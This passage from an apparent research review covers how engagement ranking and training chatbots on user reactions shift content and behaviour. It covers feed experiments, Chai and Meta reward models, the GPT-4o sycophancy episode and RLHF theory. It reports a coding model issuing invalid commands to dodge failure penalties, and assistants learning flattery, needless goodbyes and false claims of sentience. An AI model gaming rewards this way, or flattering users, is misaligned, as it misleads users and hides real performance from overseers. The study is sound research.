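The evidence on what engagement ranking selects is much better. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings typically vary. Social scientists often call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

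| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with the most recent tweets |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets (political only) | −0.18 |

In Twitter's own experiments, the ranked feed had made people spend more time on the platform. Yet participants valued its tweets only slightly more overall, and they valued its political tweets less than those they would have seen in a chronological feed. This matches the pattern in the invented example.

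The audit captured a single point in time and people's reactions right after reading each tweet, so it doesn't show lasting changes in attitude. It may also understate the effect of ranking. People often follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, so past ranking also shapes their chronological feed.

A separate study, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, estimated that ranking made posts from far-left accounts 22% more visible to far-left users who followed them, with a confidence interval of 5% to 43%. The study included only 51 such users.

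### Experiments that changed attitudes

Researchers have to vary such content at random to find out whether it changes people. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that did this on X without the company's help. In summer 2024, 1,256 Americans installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they loaded. A language model picked out political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. These posts made up about a tenth of the average feed.

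After three days without changes, the extension either pushed hostile posts far down the feed or added more of them for a week. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with control groups, those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Both intervals come close to zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions.

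Anger and sadness also changed by four to five points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but the researchers found no such difference in the survey after the experiment. They found no significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X. The experiment shows that hostile posts affect their readers, but not how much hostility X's own ranking adds.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. At the time, X let users choose between the two. About three quarters of the participants had been using the ranked feed beforehand, so the experiment switched ranking on for some people and off for others.

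Switching ranking on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For instance, people were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Switching ranking off had no significant effect on opinions. Neither change affected party loyalty or affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards the other party compared with feelings about one's own.

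Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed showed conservative posts and posts by political activists more often than the chronological feed did, and posts from news organisations far less often. People newly exposed to it began to follow more accounts run by conservative activists. In their chronological feeds, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points (60%) higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the ranking off would therefore not have restored the feed they had before.

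This is unusually direct evidence of both halves of a feedback loop. It's weaker evidence that followed accounts sustained the change in opinions, because no participant had the ranking switched on and then off again during the study. The researchers infer persistence from participants who had already used the ranked feed before the study and kept their followed accounts and opinions when it was switched off. Those who had chosen the chronological feed before the study were older and more educated on average. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry between switching the ranking on and switching it off, but the two groups may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how much control they like to have.

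### Experiments that found little

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. This substantially changed the political content they saw and lowered their engagement, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Other experiments in the same project reduced reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed political adverts. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) note in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that these experiments also found no effect on political attitudes.

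The best-known fear about video recommendations is that they lead people towards ever more extreme material. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site resembling YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose four more, one at a time, from sets of four recommendations. In each set, two recommendations shared the last video's political slant for some participants and three did for others.

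The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. Nearly all the differences in political attitudes were indistinguishable from zero, and the two exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, some people saw a sequence of increasingly extreme videos, and the researchers again detected no polarising effect. The real YouTube recommendations they had collected also did not become more extreme from one video to the next, though this is weak evidence about the years before YouTube changed its system in 2019.

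### Why the results can all be right

In both the Meta experiments and the study of X, switching ranking off for people who were used to it left their political attitudes unchanged. Only the study of X also switched ranking on for people who had been without it. If ranking has already influenced people's attitudes, an experiment that switches it off can easily find no effect.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from measuring different outcomes. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in opinions about current events, which may be easier to change than feelings about a whole party. Yet Piccardi and colleagues changed those feelings within a week, using a much more precise intervention that cut exposure to the most hostile political posts by 91%. Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one changes many things at once, including the amounts of news and entertainment, but may change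 exposure to hostile posts much less.

The obvious objection to the YouTube experiments is that people watched for only 23 minutes on average. Liu and colleagues answer that many studies find persuasion after much less, with a median exposure of 101 seconds in the comparable experiments they reviewed. In their own experiments, the slant of the opening video did affect moderates' opinions, so the surveys could detect persuasion. The small change in what people watched may be a bigger limitation than the short exposure. A shift of 6 to 12 percentage points over four choices amounts to between a quarter and a half of one video. The experiments are good evidence that a somewhat more slanted recommender doesn't rapidly radicalise people en masse, but they can't show what happens when small changes add up over years.

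None of these experiments measures how ranking changes what people write, either. Suppose 6% of posts were hostile before a platform introduced engagement ranking, and the share then rose to 10% because writers noticed what got attention. If ranked feeds now show 15% hostile posts and chronological feeds show 10%, an experiment comparing them will find a difference of 5 percentage points. The full effect of ranking is 9 points, but the experiment can't detect the other 4 because they appear in both groups' feeds.

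These figures are invented, but real platforms create the same incentive. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* found that posts about political opponents drew especially many comments and angry reactions, and Facebook had announced that it would give comments and reactions more weight in its ranking. Milli and colleagues warn that their audit does not capture any change in what people produce. To measure that change, researchers would need to alter the ranking for whole communities, so that writers and readers experience the new ranking together.

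### Ranking by other goals

If engagement is a poor guide to what people want, a platform could ask them. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the tweets from their audit. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want it, then built a new feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was less angry and partisan than the one Twitter ranked, and it left readers happier.

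The feed also had a drawback. It was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring the less hostile one, hostile content fell sharply and the feed no longer favoured the reader's own side. Nobody used either feed, and each drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. A real platform could offer people many more civil posts from their opponents.

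However, more contact with the other side can increase polarisation. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* describes a field experiment on Twitter in which polarisation rose after people saw posts from opinion leaders of the opposing party.

Stray and colleagues ran the largest test of alternatives on live feeds. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers compared the platforms' usual ranking with five alternatives:

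- moving up posts that show qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning
- doing the same while moving insults and outrage down
- adding political posts that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans
- replacing political posts with ones likely to interest both parties' supporters
- adding news from credible sources with varied political leanings

Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees out of 100. The effect is very small, but it is in the same direction as Piccardi and colleagues' result and came from a much longer experiment. Examined separately, only the second and fifth alternatives had a statistically significant effect on polarisation. The researchers found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

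The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people who also used the phone apps still saw the usual feeds there. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform ranked everyone's feed this way, because that would also change what is worth posting.

Engagement changed only slightly, and the direction varied by platform. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, even though the feeds made them a little less hostile.

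## Training chatbots on users' reactions

Unlike a recommender, which can only choose among existing posts, a chatbot writes its own replies. A company that trains a chatbot on users' reactions can therefore change its tone, manners and even the point at which it ends a conversation. Companies rarely publish how they do this. Three reports, one from the start-up Chai Research and two from Meta, describe systems deployed to real users and include randomised tests of the results.

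### Choosing replies that keep people talking

Chai runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company used its logs to make these characters more engaging. It labelled replies automatically based on what users did next, instead of paying people to rank them. Under one label, a reply counted as engaging if the user went on to send at least K more messages. With K = 2, every reply except the last two in a conversation counts as engaging. Under another label, a reply failed if the user pressed the button to get a different one.

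The first label is crude because it marks the final replies in every conversation as failures, even if the user left to catch a train. But a large dataset can make up for such errors. A reward model trained on 24 million labelled replies lengthened conversations by about 50%, and each tenfold increase in data had added about 11 percentage points to the gain.

The chatbot stayed the same. It wrote four replies to each message, the reward model scored them, and the app showed the highest-scoring one. The best of four random replies falls, on average, at the 80th percentile, so this method favours the more engaging replies among those the chatbot could already write. Drawing 16 replies instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 14% but took four times as much computation.

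Chai's headline results are that conversations lengthened by up to 70% and that retention, the share of new users who were active on day 30, rose by more than 30%. These figures come from different tests. The 30-day test compared three reward models with no reward model, using groups of at least 10,000 new users:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
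| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points. The label that lengthened conversations most brought the fewest people back, so conversation length is a poor substitute for retention. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of moreish content would predict this if people sent some of the extra messages after they would have preferred to stop, but the test can't show whether they did.

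Users' ratings were less useful than their behaviour. About 84% of ratings were the maximum four stars, and a reward model trained to predict four stars had no clear effect on conversation length. Irvine and colleagues planned to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn on new conversations, but in this work they ran the loop only once.

### Training on hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, went further and changed the chatbot itself. Users of Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, can hold down on a reply to add a heart, called a Love reaction. The researchers wanted a signal that was plentiful enough, easy to interpret and linked to long-term satisfaction. They checked how Love, thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions related to whether new users were still active in their second week. A rate of Love reactions 10 percentage points higher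 on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

These figures compare different people, and users who give hearts may already like the assistant more. If so, getting people to give more hearts wouldn't make them more likely to return. Han and colleagues adjusted for how much people used the assistant on the first day, but their published results from the live test cover hearts, not retention.

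Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, so the researchers built a training set of a million replies in which 10% had one. The resulting reward model scores a reply that got a heart above one that didn't 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the share of replies that got hearts in live tests. However, the model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals because users rarely give hearts to refusals.

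Training combined this reward with rewards for helpfulness and safety, both based on expert annotators' judgements. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts varied.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts in the live test | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
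| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts. The 28% gain means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from about 1% to 19% and is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may send many. The measures of helpfulness and safety both got worse, and the aggressive version lost a good deal of helpfulness, although Han and colleagues describe the method as maintaining both.

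Users often add a heart when a conversation closes warmly, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Training on hearts therefore made the assistant say goodbye more often, with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", whether or not the user was leaving. In one example, a user greeted the assistant and it replied that it had been nice chatting. Of the two versions trained on hearts, the aggressive one answered a string of gibberish with one goodbye after another. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

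Chai's first label would have had the opposite effect, because a farewell tends to end the conversation and so counts as a failure. But a chatbot can also find shortcuts to a reward for continued conversation. In the logs studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, and over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are correlations among unusually heavy users and don't show that the messages caused the extra length. But a reward model trained to predict continuation learns from such correlations, whatever their cause.

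### Fifteen versions of one chatbot

Meta also lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how the company developed 15 versions of the underlying model between January 2024 and April 2025. The last eight followed the public launch in July 2024. Each round has five steps:

1. Meta logs conversations with the current version, filters them for privacy and safety, and picks a varied sample in which no character accounts for more than 3%.
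2. Trained annotators compare pairs of replies and choose the more engaging one.
3. Meta trains reward models on these choices.
4. The company generates several replies to each logged conversation and trains the new version on those with high scores. Reinforcement learning then raises the scores further.
5. The new version goes through a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. Once released, it produces the logs for the next round.

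One of the reward models reads two replies together and gives a number s, which is positive if the first reply seems better. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns this into a probability, and training minimises the pairwise preference loss:

L = −[t × log σ(s) + (1 − t) × log(1 − σ(s))]

Here t is 1 if the annotator chose the first reply and 0 if they chose the second. When s = 2, the model gives the first reply an 88% chance of being chosen. The loss is then 0.13 if the annotator chose that reply and 2.13 if not, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

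A second reward model scores each reply on its own, and the difference between the two scores replaces s. Reinforcement learning uses the individual scores. Han and colleagues trained their helpfulness model the same way, so if the score gap were the same on every prompt, the fall from 1.53 to 1.28 would imply that annotators prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time.

The A/B tests measure two kinds of engagement:

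breadth = average over all users of (days active / days in the test)
depth = total activity / number of users active at least once

Suppose four people are in a seven-day test. One sends 70 messages over all seven days, another sends 4 messages on one day, and two send none. Breadth is 8 active days out of a possible 28, or 29%, and depth is 37 messages per active user. If a new version drives away the occasional user, breadth falls to 25% but depth rises to 70. A gain in depth is therefore hard to interpret if breadth has fallen.

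| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward win rate on user traffic | Reward win rate on internal traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |

The first two columns of results compare each version with the one before. The win rate is how often the reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old version's. Four of the eight public versions had statistically significant gains in both breadth and depth. Some of the improvement came from changes other than training on conversations, such as letting the characters generate images on request, which added 1.7% to breadth in version 9.

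Optimising for engagement also reduced some problems that users would plausibly have complained about. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. But scores on a test of difficult mathematics fell from 68% for the general-purpose model that Meta started from to 50.5% for version 7.

### Why version 12 failed

Version 12 had the highest reward score on user traffic of any version, yet people in the test used it slightly less. A reward model only estimates how engaging a reply is, so its score reflects both the reply's real appeal and the model's errors. Reinforcement learning favors replies that score higher, whether they are more appealing or the reward model overrates them. Early on, writing better replies may be the easiest way to raise the score, but with more training, a growing part of the increase can come from overrated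 replies.

On internal traffic, which comes from conversations with Meta's own staff and contractors, version 12 lost to its predecessor more often than it won. If its replies had been more engaging, its score should have risen there too. Nie and colleagues conclude that the version had overfitted, meaning that training had fitted it to peculiarities of the user conversations behind the reward model without making its replies more engaging to people in general.

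Reward models also go out of date quickly. One trained on annotations up to mid-November 2024 correctly predicted annotators' choices in a batch of live chats from late December only 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Adding that batch to the training data raised the figure to 67%. Some of this gain comes from testing the model on a batch it was trained on, but earlier batches show the same pattern.

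In a separate A/B test, Meta trained two copies of the same model, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. The first scored 10.6% higher on engagement depth and 1.6% higher on engagement breadth. Such measurements of how users' conversations affect the system are rare. The test shows that recent conversations made the next version more engaging than older ones did, but not whether previous versions of the model had changed what people wrote.

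After version 12, Meta adopted a rule that win rates should stay below 65% and ideally around 60%. Meta's results give this threshold little support, because versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it on user traffic and did well. The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12 but 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. Any such rule is still partly a guess, because there is only one clear failure to learn from.

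### Whose judgement supplies the reward

Although Meta had logged reactions from millions of conversations, the annotators' rankings supplied the main reward. The company trained models to predict user signals, such as a thumbs-up or another message within ten minutes, but judged them unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning. People seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and are more likely to give one to the final answer, so the reward favours long answers over useful questions. They also tend to react at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and flattery, which led to the goodbyes in Meta AI. Because reaction rates differ between activities, a reward model can also predict reactions well by recognising romantic role-play without judging the quality of the reply.

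Meta kept two of these signals, continued conversations and thumbs-up, and used them only to help choose which replies to train on. Annotators can filter out some of the shortcuts, but they still ranked replies by how engaging the replies were, so the goal was much the same.

A chatbot's quirks can also pass from one version to the next without anyone rewarding them, even if users never change. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the logged conversations.

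Other companies draw on both sources. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to rate and criticise replies to real ChatGPT conversations, partly to make the assistant less sycophantic. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two replies, which ChatGPT offered millions of times a day. Prerelease versions trained heavily on such signals hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning.

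*AIGQ* (2026) describes a language model that suggests searches on the home page of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The model is updated daily through reinforcement learning, with a reward based on users' clicks. In a 30-day A/B test, the new system raised orders attributed to its suggestions by 10% and seven-day retention by 3.7%. Turning on the daily updates increased the click rate.

Cursor also trains its coding model directly on users' reactions. Jackson and colleagues report that in A/B tests, 2.3% more of the model's edits stayed in people's code and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied messages. At first, Cursor discarded training examples in which the model issued an invalid command. The model then began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the penalty for failing, until the engineers counted invalid commands as failures.

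Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when real people need working results. This is plausible for programming, where a bad edit soon breaks something, but much less convincing for conversation, because someone who enjoys a flattering reply may never find out what was wrong with it.

### A/B tests as selection pressure

A simple model shows how strongly A/B tests can push a product towards retention, even without training on user data. Suppose that developers make changes for unrelated reasons, and that the changes' true effects on retention follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of d. If the company releases only the changes that raise retention and otherwise keeps the old version, the average gain per test is

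d / √(2π), or about 0.4 × d

With d = 1%, retention rises by 0.4% per test on average, even though nobody designed the changes to raise it. Real tests contain random error, so the company will sometimes release a change that does harm or reject one that would have helped. If the error has a standard deviation of e, the average gain falls to

0.4 × d² / √(d² + e²)

which is 0.36% when e is half a percent.

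A/B testing exerts weak pressure compared with training, because each test gives the company only one decision about a whole version. Han and colleagues' reinforcement learning ran for about 10,000 steps of 128 prompts each and picked the best of four replies to every prompt, making more than a million choices in a day or two. But the gains from repeated A/B tests add up. If each test raised retention by 0.36% and the gains lasted, 50 tests a year would raise it by about 20%.

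The test also doesn't show why people come back, and the flattering GPT-4o update did well with its trial users. The cause is harder to find when a release combines many changes, as releases often do. OpenAI, for example, tests many small adjustments separately and then merges them into one model, so a trial of the merged model doesn't show which adjustment users responded to.

CharacterFlywheel used this kind of selection in addition to annotators. Meta compared two reinforcement learning methods in an A/B test and adopted the one that gave 1.5% more breadth. User behaviour influenced how Meta trained the characters, though it was not the main reward.

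### What a seven-day test cannot see

A week may be too short even to rank versions by retention. In Chai's 30-day test, the advantage of all three reward models grew throughout the month. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) later compared several chatbots on the same app. One of them, Vicuna, started with lower retention than the control model but lost users more slowly. A company that stopped such a test early could discard the version that would have kept more users in the long run.

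The total effect of many releases is also uncertain. Multiplying the results of all eight public versions of CharacterFlywheel gives a rise of about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth, but this assumes that every gain lasted and that the effects compound. To check these totals, Meta would have had to keep a random group of users on the first version throughout. Nie and colleagues report strong growth in engagement over the period but say the new models were not the only cause.

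Engagement can also rise while people become worse off. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with chatbots to less human contact and, through that, to lower well-being. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start were more engaged at the follow-up. If developers judged an A/B test by active days and messages, this heavier use would count as a success.

Finally, comparing each version with the previous one hides changes that both test groups share, as in the experiments on ranked feeds. If version 13 had made people want more attention from their characters, many users in both groups of the version 14 test would already have wanted it. Chai's 30-day tests avoided this problem by using only new users, but they covered just one round of the loop.

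## Why training on approval makes assistants more agreeable

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case of users' approval making an assistant more flattering. OpenAI trained the model partly on users' ratings, then released it partly because users in an A/B test liked it. OpenAI's explanation of what went wrong differs in some details from the account employees later gave the New York Times.

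### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

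A modest increase in the weight given to user ratings can be enough to make training favor flattery over frankness. Suppose the main reward scores a frank reply 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering reply 2 points higher. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the frank reply scores 0.4 points higher overall (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). If they count for 40%, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI's account doesn't include the weights.

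OpenAI's prerelease checks did not include a sycophancy test, and its other evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but according to OpenAI the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The company gave more weight to trial users' reactions than to the testers' impressions. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. Restoring the previous version took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from that week, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

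OpenAI also said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Later tests suggest there is a broad effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by placing a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

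### What employees told the New York Times

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four said users preferred the replies of the new version, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its own account, OpenAI lists usage patterns among the things its A/B tests measure but gives no result for them.

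A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. These accounts are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag the problem, unless the discussion took place outside the formal tests.

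The newspaper also reports that staff traced the flattery to training that gave too much weight to conversations users had liked. OpenAI was more cautious in its published explanation, saying only that each of several changes may have contributed. The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, was itself an update from late March. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

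The company and its employees agree that good user reactions got the model released, so the evidence for that is strong. The ratings plausibly also made the model flattering, but this rests on the company's own diagnosis. Neither account includes an experiment that trained a copy of HH without the thumbs-up reward, which would show whether that reward caused the flattery.

### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

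Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a preference for agreement can grow during training. The standard goal of RLHF is to raise the average reward while keeping the new model close to the old one. The exact solution multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that depends on its reward:

new probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

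Here β sets how strongly training favors high rewards, and Z rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Real training only approximates this solution.

Suppose a user states a false belief, which the model endorses 30% of the time and corrects 70% of the time. Endorsements earn a higher reward than corrections, and β times the difference is 1. Training then multiplies the odds of an endorsement by e, or about 2.72:

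0.3 × 2.72 / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7) ≈ 0.54

| Replies that endorse the belief | At the start | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsure model | 30% | 54% | 76% | 90% |
| Confident model | 1% | 3% | 7% | 17% |

A model that almost never endorses the belief gives training little to amplify, at least at first.

The later columns also assume, beyond the theory itself, that the developer starts each update from the newest model and that the reward gap stays the same. Each update then keeps the previous log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) in full and adds 1, so the loop gain is exactly 1 and only the ceiling of 100% stops the growth. In practice the gap could narrow as people tire of flattery, or widen as they get used to it.

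If a developer instead starts each update from the same original model, an unchanged reward gives 54% after every update. OpenAI describes a similar process, in which each update involves new training from a pretrained model. Sycophancy could then build up over several releases if users' ratings changed or were given more weight. It could also carry over through the example responses that OpenAI uses early in training, because some of them come from existing models.

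The general theorem allows every response to have a different reward. Agreement changes by

Cov(agreement, exp(β × reward)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance over the old model's responses. Agreement rises if endorsements are over-represented among the responses with high rewards, and falls if they are under-represented.

Whether training raises or lowers agreement can even depend on its strength. Suppose all corrections score 1, while 90% of endorsements score 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually charming, score 4. Endorsements average only 0.4, so weak training (β = 0.1) lowers agreement from 30% to 29%. Stronger training (β = 1) gives the charming endorsements much more weight, and agreement rises to 50%. A developer who tested the reward with weak training would get a misleadingly good result.

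### Whether people really prefer agreement

The reward gap comes from people's choices between a reply that endorses the false belief and one that corrects it. If the reward model fits those choices perfectly, the gap equals the average log-odds that people choose the endorsement. With β = 1, the gap in the worked example corresponds to people choosing the endorsement 73% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also judges the reply, since someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer replies that agree with it. Users who give a thumbs-up are judging replies to their own messages, unlike contractors who rate other people's conversations.

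They did not test the conjecture, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues partly checked it by using a language model to grade how agreeable the replies in three sets of human judgements were.

| Dataset | Who judged | Preferred reply more agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable | Gap | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of users | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
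| Chatbot Arena | Real users comparing two models | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In the remaining comparisons, the two replies were equally agreeable. The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it concerns claims that deserve agreement, such as correct factual ones. The large exception is the 23-point gap in Chatbot Arena, where real users often preferred replies that validated a moral or interpersonal claim the grader judged invalid. This fits the conjecture, but the datasets also differ in topics, instructions and models, and the overall gap is no larger in Chatbot Arena than among the crowdworkers.

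The worked example also seems to assume a strong bias. When two replies in Chatbot Arena differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time. If that held for false beliefs too, one update with β = 1 would raise agreement from 30% to 38%, not to the example's 54%. This estimate is rough because the grader used a seven-point scale and most of the claims were not simple falsehoods.

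AI judges can bring in the same bias as human judges, though Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for replacing human judgements with explicit rules or AI judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rubrics for 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony. The social harmony rubric rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained copies of a small model on each rubric and on its opposite. After ten training steps, the copies trained on the values agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than those trained on the opposites, and after 1,000 steps the difference was 3 points (39.9% against 36.9%). The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

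### Tests of the theory and a penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added either a wrong answer suggested by the user or an objection to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The endorsements had a higher average score than the corrections on 30–40% of the prompts.

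They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, much as Chai's app does. As the number of candidates grew, the selected reply endorsed the mistake more often on prompts where endorsements scored higher, and less often on the others. The theory correctly predicted the direction of change in both groups, though truthful replies scored higher on most prompts. Across the whole set, the model was more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning than before it.

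Their proposed remedy changes the reward:

corrected reward = reward − λ × A

A is 1 if the reply endorses a false belief and 0 otherwise. The penalty λ is just large enough to stop training from raising the rate of endorsement:

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) among endorsements and m₀ is the average among corrections. If the formula gives a negative number, the penalty is set to zero. In the worked example, λ equals the reward gap, so agreement stays at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the model trained with this penalty is the closest to the one ordinary training would have produced, among all models that endorse the belief no more often than the original did. The penalty therefore changes the rest of what the model learned in training as little as possible. It does not remove sycophancy that the original model already had.

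Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty, although they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting a similar agreement score reduced sycophancy. The detector that supplies A is hard to build because it must identify false beliefs and distinguish neutral replies from mild endorsements, and training may exploit its errors. Calculating λ separately for every prompt would also take too much computation, so the researchers suggest a single value for all false beliefs. This keeps average agreement steady, but agreement can still rise on some prompts.

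### When only a few users reward flattery

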